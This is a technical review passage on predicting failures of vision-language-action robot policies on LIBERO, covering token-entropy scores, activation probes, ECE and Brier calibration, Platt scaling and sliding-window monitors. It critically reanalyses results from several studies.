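| Probe on layer 10 | 0.801 | – |
| Probe on layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Difference between average failed and successful activations, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | – |

The probe's 0.972 overstates how well it would work in practice. The rollouts used to fit and test it shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so it could have learned what these particular rollouts look like. The failure times come from automatic rules that nobody audited, and a rollout that triggers no other rule counts as failing at the time limit, so the probe may partly be detecting how far the task has progressed. The drop to 0.689 under camera jitter suggests that some of the signal is specific to the original conditions. A third test, with altered colours, produced no failures at all,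 which is odd because the policy failed 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images.

A score with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms, because steps near a failure are rare. At most 16 steps of a 520-step rollout, or about 3%, are labeled as near a failure. A score that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 14 steps correctly and 25 wrongly. In a calibration check on unaltered images, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores, the layer-16 probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been correct, since many rollouts with unaltered images also fail.

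In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on the activations of pi0.5's action-generating module. On LIBERO, the best predictor of failure was the confidence of a probe for the arm's direction of movement. Probes for the gripper's state were weaker predictors. This gives some support to the idea behind token scores, because the best internal signal was a kind of confidence about the next action, but pi0.5 provides no token probabilities for comparison.

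Yang and Mokalla also found that the model's attention, meaning how it weights different parts of the image, helped predict failure. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* found otherwise in three models that answer questions about images. Across more than 50,000 samples, the structure of the models' attention had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (about 0.001), while agreement between repeated answers had a correlation of 0.429.

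None of these studies shows that activations beat token probabilities when detectors are trained on both in the same way. Mahato and Ren compared their probe with action disagreement, and *SAFE* compared trained detectors with fixed rules. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' network matched such trained detectors using only OpenVLA's token probabilities. Much of the detectors' advantage on LIBERO-10 therefore seems to come from learning from labelled failures, and the evidence that activations add anything further is weak.

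### Successful rollouts with high entropy

Successful rollouts can also look uncertain. Tang and colleagues attribute this to harmless noise and small corrections that don't affect the task. When they scored each OpenVLA rollout by its highest entropy or by the mean of its top 5% of entropy values, the results were consistently worse than with the plain mean, because successful rollouts also have brief spikes while the robot handles objects.

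A policy may also look certain because it isn't trying to recover from a mistake. After a missed grasp, a policy that goes back for the object is in a situation that the demonstrations rarely cover, so its entropy may rise. A policy that carries on to the plate without it is repeating a familiar movement. If so, an entropy alarm would stop robots that are correcting their mistakes and miss those that aren't. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it fits Valle and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA was more uncertain in its clumsy successes than in its failures.

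*Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that confidence correlates with success. In 2,000 LIBERO rollouts by a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs discrete tokens, a higher mean log-probability was associated with a higher success rate. Differences between tasks, and the steps after a mistake, could account for part of this correlation.

Chen and colleagues then used confidence to improve the policy without any success labels. For each task, they took the most confident rollout in a batch as an example and rewarded the policy for moving similarly. Average success for the token-based models reached 97.2%. This suggests that confidence can help pick a good attempt from several at the same task. Judging whether a single attempt is about to fail is harder because there is nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues also found raw confidence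 alone inadequate as a reward.

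## Checking and correcting calibration before the robot moves

Before the robot moves, the policy has only an image and an instruction, so a score read then can't reflect a missed grasp or a fallen bottle. At most, the policy's token probabilities could forecast whether the attempt will succeed. That forecast could help a person decide whether to let the robot start, but only if it is well calibrated.

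Zollo and Zemel ran the main test of this in a paper first posted in July 2025 and since revised. They tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on the four LIBERO suites, and also tested OpenVLA on three of the suites with its weights stored in 8 bits and in 4 bits to save memory. There are 22 pairs of model and suite, with 500 rollouts each. They used their default confidence measure, the arithmetic mean over the tokens of the first action.

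Researchers have asked whether more successful robot policies are also better calibrated. A 2017 study argued that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, which suggested that accuracy came at the expense of calibration. Later work found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated. If the same is true of robot policies, developers can train for success and correct the policies' confidence afterwards.

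### Computing the expected calibration error

Zollo and Zemel sort the 500 rollouts by confidence and divide them into 12 equal-size bins of about 42 rollouts each. The table shows the ECE calculation for invented data with four bins.

| Bin | Rollouts | Average confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 0.70 | 95 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.0150 |
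| 2 | 125 | 0.85 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.92 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.0300 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.97 | 105 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.0325 |
| All | 500 | 0.86 | 400 | 0.80 | | **0.0900** |

The ECE is 0.09. With a single bin it would be 0.06, because the policy's underconfidence in the first bin would partly cancel its overconfidence in the other three.

Small bins also add noise. If the true success rate in a bin of 42 rollouts is 83%, the observed rate will typically be off by about five percentage points. Without a correction for this, even a perfectly calibrated policy would have an ECE of about 0.05, so 0.06 is close to the lowest value to expect from 500 rollouts.

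### Results for the 22 pairs

Each cell gives the ECE, with the success rate in brackets.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.088 (82.8%) | 0.060 (88.0%) | 0.151 (75.8%) | 0.381 (53.2%) |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | 0.070 (84.4%) | 0.057 (87.6%) | 0.140 (76.0%) | – |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | 0.067 (82.2%) | 0.091 (85.0%) | 0.161 (71.2%) | – |
| MolmoAct | 0.113 (86.0%) | 0.046 (93.6%) | 0.129 (84.6%) | 0.175 (77.2%) |
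| UniVLA | 0.162 (97.2%) | 0.082 (96.2%) | 0.116 (95.8%) | 0.134 (93.2%) |
| NORA | 0.099 (89.4%) | 0.210 (96.0%) | 0.065 (88.0%) | 0.184 (67.4%) |

A higher success rate always came with a lower ECE for full-precision OpenVLA and for MolmoAct. OpenVLA's ECE ranged from 0.060 on LIBERO-Object to 0.381 on LIBERO-10. Reducing the precision of OpenVLA's weights made little difference to its calibration.

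UniVLA and NORA do not follow this pattern. UniVLA had both its highest success rate and its worst ECE on LIBERO-Spatial, and NORA had both on LIBERO-Object. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference comes from what the tokens represent. The training loss for OpenVLA and MolmoAct applies directly to bins on each axis of movement, so their token probabilities may follow task success more closely. UniVLA's learned codes and NORA's compressed tokens represent movement less directly.

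A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that average confidence changes little from suite to suite, while the success rate changes a lot. The average confidence can't differ from the success rate by more than the ECE. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, it must have been close to 0.91, because the policy was clearly overconfident. If OpenVLA was also overconfident on the other suites, its average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.94 on all four, while its success rate ranged from 53% to 88%. A higher success rate then lowers the ECE by coming closer to a nearly fixed confidence. UniVLA was mostly underconfident, so a higher success rate is further above its confidence.

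### Comparison with a constant forecast

ECE doesn't show whether the forecasts are useful. One check is to compare them with a forecast that is the same for every rollout. If a share $s$ of the rollouts succeeds and the forecast is always $c$, the Brier score is

$$s(1-c)^2 + (1-s)c^2 = s(1-s) + (c-s)^2$$

If a predictor always states the same confidence $c$, its expected Brier score is lowest when $c$ equals the success rate $s$, which gives a score of $s(1-s)$. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-10 was 0.532, so always stating 0.532 would give a Brier score of 0.532 × 0.468 = 0.249. OpenVLA's token confidence did worse, with a Brier score of 0.398.

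Each cell of the table gives one pair's Brier score for the token confidence and then $s(1-s)$, using the success rates that Zollo and Zemel report.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.150 / 0.142 | 0.108 / 0.106 | 0.207 / 0.183 | 0.398 / 0.249 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | 0.138 / 0.132 | 0.110 / 0.109 | 0.205 / 0.182 | – |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | 0.149 / 0.146 | 0.135 / 0.128 | 0.231 / 0.205 | – |
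| MolmoAct | 0.134 / 0.120 | 0.062 / 0.060 | 0.146 / 0.130 | 0.205 / 0.176 |
| UniVLA | 0.064 / 0.027 | 0.054 / 0.037 | 0.066 / 0.040 | 0.092 / 0.063 |
| NORA | 0.105 / 0.095 | 0.090 / 0.038 | 0.111 / 0.106 | 0.260 / 0.220 |

The token confidence is worse in all 22 pairs. The gap is smallest for 8-bit OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object, at about 0.001.

A score that ranks rollouts well can still lose to a constant if its overall level is wrong. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a standard decomposition that separates the two effects. Let $C$ be the confidence and $\eta$ the success rate among rollouts with that confidence. Their formula can be rearranged as

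$$\text{Brier} = s(1-s) + \mathbb{E}\left[(C - \eta)^2\right] - \text{Var}(\eta)$$

The second term is the calibration error. The third measures how much the success rate varies between low-confidence and high-confidence rollouts, and is zero if confidence is unrelated to the outcome. Zollo and Zemel also report a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and success rate, and its square roughly equals the second term. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 this gives 0.390² = 0.152, so the third term must be about 0.249 + 0.152 − 0.398 = 0.003.

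That is about 1% of $s(1-s)$. The same calculation gives at most about 4% for any of the 22 pairs, and sorting rollouts into 12 bins at random would give about 2%. So confidence at the first step is a very weak predictor of which rollouts in a suite will succeed. The estimate is rough because it ignores variation within each bin, but it is consistent with the near-chance AUROCs of static scores on long tasks.

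The comparison favours the constant forecast because it assumes $s$ is known before the robot runs, whereas the raw confidence needs no test rollouts. But estimating $s$ takes few rollouts. With $n$ labelled rollouts from the same mix of tasks, the estimated rate has an expected Brier score of $s(1-s)(1 + 1/n)$. For OpenVLA, the estimated rate matches the raw confidence on average after two rollouts on LIBERO-10 and about 20 on LIBERO-Spatial. Raw confidence is therefore most useful on a new task with no rollouts, where its accuracy is also least certain.

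With enough data, each task's success rate is a better baseline than the rate for the whole suite. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, predicting the suite's rate of 0.8 for every task gives a Brier score of 0.16. Predicting each task's own rate lowers the score to 0.12.

Zollo and Zemel's control gives every rollout the average confidence of its pair, not the success rate, so any overconfidence remains. The control changed the NLL more than the Brier score in several settings, because a failure has an NLL of 2.3 at a confidence of 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. They conclude that the match between average confidence and success rate explains only part of the link between task success and calibration.

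### Platt scaling

Overconfidence is easy to correct with labelled rollouts. Platt scaling replaces each confidence $c$ with

$$g(c) = \sigma(\alpha c + \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

and chooses the two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise the NLL on a set of rollouts with known outcomes. The robot's actions don't change.

For example, if the fit gives $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -8$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.82, 0.90 becomes 0.73, and 0.80 becomes 0.50. If the confidence is unrelated to the outcome, the best fit is close to $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and every rollout gets the constant forecast $s$.

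Something close to this would probably happen on LIBERO-10. According to the decomposition above, even a perfect correction would lower OpenVLA's Brier score only from 0.398 to about 0.246, while the constant forecast gets 0.249. Nearly all of the improvement would come from learning the success rate.

The correction also depends on that success rate staying the same. OpenVLA's average confidence seems to have been about 0.91 on both LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-10. A correction fitted on LIBERO-Spatial would lower it to about 0.83, but the success rate was 53% on LIBERO-10, so the corrected forecast there would still be about 0.30 too high.

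### A separate correction for each dimension

The usual confidence score averages over all seven dimensions of the movement, which assumes that each is equally well calibrated. To check this, Zollo and Zemel treated the probability of each dimension's selected token as a separate forecast of task success for MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. Expected calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. They suggest uneven data may be one cause, since demonstrations nearly always include a gripper command but may rarely include a large wrist rotation.

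Their remedy, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate pair of numbers for each of the $D$ dimensions and averages the results:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \sigma(\alpha_d\, c_d + \beta_d)$$

Here $c_d$ is the probability of the token selected for dimension $d$. The method requires each token to belong to a single axis, so it doesn't apply to UniVLA or NORA.

Zollo and Zemel fitted each correction on a random 20% of the rollouts and tested it on the other 80%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The per-dimension version consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases. It also did better than three other corrections:

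- Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number. They left it out for MolmoAct, whose action encodings vary in length.
- Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the success rate of its bin.
- Platt binning, which combines Platt scaling with binning.

The evidence for the per-dimension fit is more limited than its consistent gains suggest. The fit learns 14 parameters from only 100 rollouts, of which about 17 are failures for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial. The random splits put the same tasks on both sides of the split, so they don't test whether the correction works on a new task. The comparison also uses ECE, which can fall when forecasts move closer to the average success rate.

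### What rescaling does to the ranking

If $\alpha$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps rollouts in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A threshold on the corrected confidence flags the same rollouts as the equivalent threshold on the raw confidence, but it can be read as a probability, as in "ask for help below a 70% chance of success".

A negative $\alpha$ reverses the order. This could happen with OpenVLA, since several of its static scores have AUROCs slightly below 0.5 on LIBERO-10. But a fit on a few dozen rollouts can also get the sign wrong by chance.

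The per-dimension version can reorder rollouts. Suppose the gripper's probability is informative ($\alpha = 10$, $\beta = -8$) and the wrist's is not ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$).

| | Gripper | Wrist | Raw average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout X | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| Rollout Y | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.554 |

Y has higher raw confidence than X but lower corrected confidence, because the fitted correction gives the wrist no weight. A per-dimension fit could therefore improve failure detection as well as calibration, but Zollo and Zemel don't report whether it did.

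Temperature scaling can change the confidence ranking when there are more than two options, although *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) groups it with Platt scaling as a method that leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, one with a single rival at 0.5 and the other with 50 rivals at 0.01 each. With a temperature of 2, the first stays at 0.5 and the second falls to 0.12.

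Such changes seem to help little in practice. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that temperature scaling hardly improved failure prediction in image classifiers, and that popular calibration methods often made it worse.

### Training the policy to change its confidence

Ordinary rescaling can't improve a poor ranking, so another option is to change the token probabilities themselves. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) did this with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. Before the change, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.449 on 100 test rollouts, 42 of which failed. This figure averages the AUROCs after 130 and 260 steps, so it measures confidence early in the task, not before the robot first moves.

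Godwin paired moments from successful and failed rollouts of the same task, matched by the share of the rollout that had passed. With $c^+$ as the average token confidence at the successful moment and $c^-$ at the failed one, the training loss was

$$\left[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\right]^2$$

The loss is zero when confidence at the successful moment is at least 0.2 higher than at the other moment. If the two confidences are 0.90 and 0.85, the gap is 0.15 too small, so the loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

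The AUROC rose to an average of 0.739 over three training runs, but the policy's actions changed too, and its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple linear classifier trained on the unchanged policy's internal features reached 0.644 without affecting the robot's behaviour. The difference of 0.096 had a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.202, which isn't enough to establish that retraining was better. Godwin didn't measure calibration. The loss pushes the scores for successes and failures apart but doesn't make a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of success.

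### A later test with another policy

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested token probabilities before execution on a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs discrete tokens. It also tested the average confidence over reworded instructions, Zollo and Zemel's method, covered in a later section, and applied Platt scaling to the result. The table gives the Brier scores and $s(1-s)$, computed from the reported success rates $s$.

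| Suite | Success rate | Constant forecast | Token probability | Reworded instructions and Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.182 |
| Object | 68.8% | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.214 |
| Goal | 88.2% | 0.104 | 0.194 | 0.115 |

Token probability did worse than the constant forecast on all three suites, as it did in Zollo and Zemel's tests. But OpenVLA was overconfident, whereas this policy was mostly underconfident, since its ECE on LIBERO-Goal was 0.291 although only 11.8% of rollouts failed. A correction fitted for one policy therefore can't be reused for another.

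After Platt scaling, the confidence scores perform about as well as the constant forecast on two suites and worse on the third. Huang and colleagues explain that the original scores were tightly concentrated, so Platt scaling moved them close to the average success rate. This gives a low ECE but leaves little difference between the scores for successes and failures.

Their tests of pi0.5, which has no token probabilities, show the same problem with ECE. Always predicting the success rate gave the lowest ECE of the four methods they compared (0.017) but an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

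Before the robot moved, even the proposed method hardly did better than a constant forecast. It measures how similar the policy's internal features are to those from successful demonstrations, then applies Platt scaling. On OpenVLA-OFT, its Brier scores on the three suites were 0.188, 0.207 and 0.089, while constant forecasts for the same rollouts would score 0.189, 0.211 and 0.088. The starting states of a LIBERO task look much alike, so the first image may contain little information about which attempts will fail. If so, the poor forecasts are not due only to token probabilities, and no score computed before the first movement would do much better on these suites.

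### Real robots and unfamiliar conditions

Zollo and Zemel acknowledge that they tested only in simulation on LIBERO, with policies already fine-tuned on its task suites and mostly familiar conditions. LIBERO doesn't reproduce sensor noise, delays or hardware faults. They also didn't test policies that output continuous actions, and they note that a well-calibrated policy may still fail often.

Nobody appears to have measured the ECE of action-token confidence on a physical robot. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues came closest by reporting Brier scores for static token scores over a rollout. On unseen tasks, the best Brier score was 0.257 for OpenVLA on the WidowX arm and 0.281 for pi0-FAST on the Franka arm. Always predicting the success rate would have been better, at about 0.25 on both. The token scores are averages of entropy or negative log-probability used directly as probabilities of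 failure, so rescaling them might improve the results.

Huang and colleagues tested their own method, which doesn't use token probabilities, in 151 rollouts on a Franka arm. The method had a higher (worse) Brier score than the constant forecast on all three tasks.

| Task | Successes | Their method | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
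| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Such small samples are a problem for any calibration study on real robots. With 50 rollouts in ten bins and a success rate of 80%, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an ECE of about 0.13 from chance alone. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) had only 12 to 14 successful real-robot rollouts for calibration in each run, too few to include the real robot in its analysis of statistical guarantees. Zollo and Zemel used 11,000 rollouts and estimate that an equivalent study on hardware would need thousands.

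Some studies need less data because they use "calibration" in a different sense. Römer and colleagues compute the average uncertainty at the first observation for each task and check whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. A rank correlation of −1 between the two is a perfect result. This measures only how well the score ranks tasks, so a score could achieve −1 without giving a usable probability of success.

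Calibration can deteriorate under new conditions. *RoboJev* (2026) is a vision-language model that judges from images whether a robot has succeeded. Its ECE was 0.032 on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, but rose to 0.148 on unfamiliar domains, where its probabilities were often too low. Judging an attempt from images of it is easier than forecasting the outcome from the first image, yet RoboJev still needed labelled examples from the new setting to choose a sensible threshold.

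## Combining scores over a whole rollout

Before the robot first moves, a monitor has one set of token probabilities. It then receives a new set at every step, for up to 520 steps in a LIBERO-10 rollout, and needs a rule for weighting them.

### Five rules

Let $e_t$ be the score at step $t$, such as the average entropy of OpenVLA's seven tokens.

| Rule | Value at step $t$ | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
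| Current step | $e_t$ | Whether a high value lasts |
| Short window | Mean of the last $w$ values | Events much shorter than $w$ steps |
| Running average | Mean of all values so far | Late changes, because the earlier steps dilute them |
| Whole-rollout mean | Nothing until the rollout ends | Any chance to intervene |
| Maximum | Highest value so far | Whether the peak was a harmless blip |

The rules can also be combined. For example, flagging a rollout when its highest window mean crosses a fixed threshold is equivalent to raising an alarm when any window mean crosses it.

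Three invented rollouts show how much the choice matters:

- A success lasts 280 steps and has an entropy of 0.40, except for five steps at 2.00.
- A failure lasts 520 steps and has an entropy of 0.30, except for a bad stretch of 60 steps at 0.90.
- In another failure, the robot freezes and the entropy stays at 0.20 for all 520 steps.

| Rollout | Whole-rollout mean | Maximum | Highest 60-step mean |
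|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a blip | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| Failure with a bad stretch | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Frozen failure | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the window ranks the failure with the bad stretch above the success. None of the rules detects the frozen robot, because its entropy never rises.

Averaging also delays the alarm. Suppose the entropy jumps from 0.30 to 0.90 at step 200 and stays there, and the threshold is 0.60. The current-step score crosses the threshold immediately. The average over the last 60 steps reaches it 30 steps later, or 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second. The running average over the whole rollout reaches it 200 steps later, or 10 seconds.

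### How calibration changes during a task

Zollo and Zemel tracked the confidence of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version through rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. They divided each rollout into 100 equal parts and, at each point, computed the ECE and Brier score across a suite's 500 rollouts. They computed both scores for the current step's confidence, the average confidence over the last five steps, and the average over all steps so far.

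With the current step alone, calibration improved sharply from the start to about halfway through the rollout in all six settings. It then levelled off or got worse, in some cases almost returning to its starting level. The gap in average confidence between successes and failures also tended to be widest near the middle and closed towards the end. UniVLA's calibration similarly improved and then worsened.

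Irreversible failures may explain the late decline, because the policy can still be sure of its next movement after the task is lost.

The five-step average improved the Brier score most clearly around the middle of the task, though it didn't always improve the ECE. Averaging all the steps so far kept improving the Brier score throughout the rollout but generally worsened the ECE. This running average gave failures lower confidence than successes, yet barely varied between rollouts. Near the end, almost none of the rollouts in the lowest-confidence bin succeeded, although their confidence was still high. The running average therefore separates successes from failures better but is badly overconfident about failures. Platt scaling could correct the overconfidence.

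These results use percent completion, which is the current step divided by the rollout's total number of steps, and that total is unknown until the rollout ends. If the step limit is 220, a failure that runs to the limit reaches 50% at step 110, while a success that takes 110 steps reaches 50% at step 55. At step 55, a monitor can't determine whether the rollout is 25% or 50% complete. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge this and suggest replacing percent completion with the elapsed steps, the expected duration of the task, or an estimate of the current phase from the camera images.

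Aligning rollouts by percentage may also make the middle of the task look more informative than it is. Halfway through a failed rollout, the robot may already have made its mistake, and part of the gap in confidence could be a result of it.

### The wine bottle

Zollo and Zemel illustrate how a monitor could use this pattern with a task from LIBERO-Goal, "put the wine bottle on the rack". Their proposed rule stops the robot when two conditions hold:

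1. The current confidence is below the 10% quantile for that point in the task, meaning that it is among the lowest tenth of the task's trials.
2. The hand is within a few inches of an object or has already touched one.

The second condition lets an uncertain robot keep moving while it can do no damage. No proximity detector was built, so this illustrates the idea without testing it.

In episode 46, confidence started below the threshold, rose, then dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through. The robot later knocked the bottle over and couldn't recover. The rule might have stopped it at the 40% mark, before it touched the bottle. Episode 49 also started below the threshold, but confidence then rose and stayed above it, and the robot succeeded. Its confidence at 98% completion would have been too low at other points in the task, which supports using a threshold that changes over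 time.

Other episodes are less clear-cut. In episode 29, confidence dipped slightly below the threshold while the robot gripped the rounded bottle, recovered on the way to the rack, and fell again as the robot set the bottle down insecurely. In episode 1, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp, but the robot succeeded anyway, so stopping would have been a false alarm.

The quantile also limits how many failures the rule can catch, because the threshold is set so that only a tenth of the trials are below it at any given point. OpenVLA failed 32% of its attempts at this task in Tang and colleagues' rollouts. At that failure rate, the rule could flag at most about a third of the failures at any one moment, although different rollouts may cross the threshold at different times.

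### A sliding window over the entropy

Tang and colleagues argue that averaging scores over a whole rollout hides the moments that matter, which they call the averaging trap. They propose a three-part remedy and tested it on 500 OpenVLA rollouts for each of the four LIBERO suites. Let $H_{t,d}$ be the entropy of the token for dimension $d$ at step $t$.

**Window.** They average the seven entropies at each step, average the result over every stretch of $w$ steps, and keep the highest value:

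$$S_{\text{window}} = \max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k, \qquad e_k = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} H_{k,d}$$

**Sign flips.** A robot that shakes or hesitates keeps reversing direction. Each entropy therefore gets a weight that depends on whether the commanded movement $a_{t,d}$ has changed sign since the previous step:

$$\alpha_{t,d} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(a_{t,d}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(a_{t-1,d}) \\ 1-\alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

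With $\alpha = 0.9$, an entropy of 0.8 counts as 0.72 at a reversal and 0.08 elsewhere.

**Dimension weights.** Each dimension gets a weight $\beta_d$ between 1 and 10, so the full score is

$$S = \max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\beta_d\,\alpha_{k,d}\,H_{k,d}$$

Tang and colleagues chose $w$, $\alpha$ and the seven $\beta_d$ by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier settings to choose which to try next. They tuned for the highest AUROC on half of the rollouts and report results on the other half. The last row of the table uses settings tuned only on LIBERO-Spatial.

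| Score (AUROC) | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Window, $w = 70$ | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Sign flips, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Window and sign flips, $w = 60$, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Full method, tuned on the same suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
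| Full method, tuned on Spatial | – | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.715 |

The window accounts for most of the improvement. It adds about 0.2 to the AUROC on Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, where mean entropy was weak. Sign flips add at most 0.04, with or without the window. Tuning adds 0.10 on LIBERO-10 and about 0.02 on Spatial and Object, but lowers the AUROC on Goal by 0.03.

Tang and colleagues present the transfer from Spatial as evidence against overfitting, since the transferred settings beat mean entropy on the other three suites. Compared with the plain 70-step window, a stricter baseline, these settings gain about 0.015 AUROC on Object and LIBERO-10 and lose 0.018 on Goal. These differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.03 with 250 test rollouts, so the settings from Spatial do roughly as well as an untuned window. The 0.838 on LIBERO-10 is higher than the window's score,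 but most of that gain depends on having labelled rollouts from that suite.

### What the tuned settings look like

The settings that the search chose don't all support the reasoning behind the method.

| Suite | Window $w$ | Flip weight $\alpha$ | Dimensions with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 93 | 0.95 | Vertical (10), gripper (10) |
| Object | 62 | 0.05 | Pitch (10), gripper (10), yaw (7.5) |
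| Goal | 72 | 0.05 | Pitch (10), gripper (10), vertical (4.6) |
| LIBERO-10 | 100 | 0.95 | Vertical (10), gripper (10), sideways (6.9) |

On Object and Goal, the flip weight is 0.05, so an entropy at a reversal counts one nineteenth as much as one during steady movement, the opposite of the stated idea. The settings transferred from Spatial, with a flip weight of 0.95, give almost the same AUROC on both suites, so reversals seem to carry little information there and the search may have fitted noise. All four flip weights are at one end or the other of the allowed range, 0.05 to 0.95.

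With a high $\alpha$, the sign-flip rule also makes OpenVLA's frequent freezes even harder to detect, because a robot that repeats the same command never reverses and so gets a lower score. The rule gives a reversal of half a millimetre the same weight as one of a centimetre.

The gripper is the only dimension with the highest possible weight on every suite. This is plausible because many failures happen at the grasp. But the weights multiply raw entropies, so a large weight may partly compensate for a dimension whose entropy is usually small.

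On Object, the full method's accuracy is less impressive than its AUROC. It classified 69.2% of the test rollouts correctly, but OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of all its rollouts on that suite, so predicting success every time would do about as well. Mean entropy was more accurate, at 74.4%, even though its AUROC was close to chance. This is partly because Tang and colleagues set the threshold to maximise the share of failures flagged minus the share of successes flagged, which isn't the same as maximising accuracy. On the other three suites, the full method beats a constant prediction of success by about 14 points on Spatial, 5 on Goal and 20 on LIBERO-10.

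The 68% success rate is well below the 88% that Zollo and Zemel measured for OpenVLA on the same suite, so some of the failures in this test may not be typical of the model.

### Were the rollouts cut to equal length?

Tang and colleagues' formula takes the maximum over the whole rollout, and they don't mention cutting rollouts to equal length, so longer failures have more chances of a high value.

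A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. A 70-step window has 451 possible positions in a 520-step LIBERO-10 failure and 217 in a 286-step success, the average success length in Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' OpenVLA rollouts. If the entropies were pure noise, the highest-scoring window would come from the failure with a probability of about 451 / (451 + 217) = 0.68, close to the reported AUROC of 0.699 for the 70-step window.

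Entropies are not pure noise, though. The highest single-step entropy also tends to be larger in longer rollouts, yet Tang and colleagues found that it predicted failure less well than the plain mean. Length may therefore explain much or little of the rise from 0.468 to 0.699. The transfer test can't settle this, because failures last longer than successes on all four suites. Tuning could also increase the influence of length, since a search for the highest AUROC will favour settings whose scores rise with length.

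The effect can be very large for this kind of score. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan et al., 2026) took the highest sliding-window mean of several uncertainty signals for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. None of the signals was token entropy, because this version of the policy outputs continuous actions. It chooses a new chunk of eight actions at each replanning step. Successes took a median of 13 replanning steps and failures took 28, and the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

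| Signal | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five replanning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement after perturbing internal activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between consecutive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, so the right-hand column is imprecise, and all four confidence intervals include 0.5.

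Cutting every rollout short works well if the failures begin before the cut. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports such a case. In the defective demonstrations, the arm dropped a bowl and kept moving until step 500, while the successful ones lasted about 325 steps. Cutting all of them at step 324 lowered the AUROC of a path-length measure from 1.000 to 0.500, although the gripper had already let go of the bowl in 91% of the defective demonstrations.

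Li and colleagues also use an alternative from survival analysis, in which they compare only the rollouts still running at each step $t$, using the scores up to $t$. These rollouts have all lasted equally long, so length cannot help separate failures from successes, and $t$ can be late in the task. On a version of LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug in the scene and 51 failures, perturbed activations and chunk inconsistency were no better than chance over the first seven replanning steps but had AUROCs of 0.70–0.79 from about the twelfth. The later AUROCs come from 85 to 175 rollouts, and the successes among them are the slow ones.

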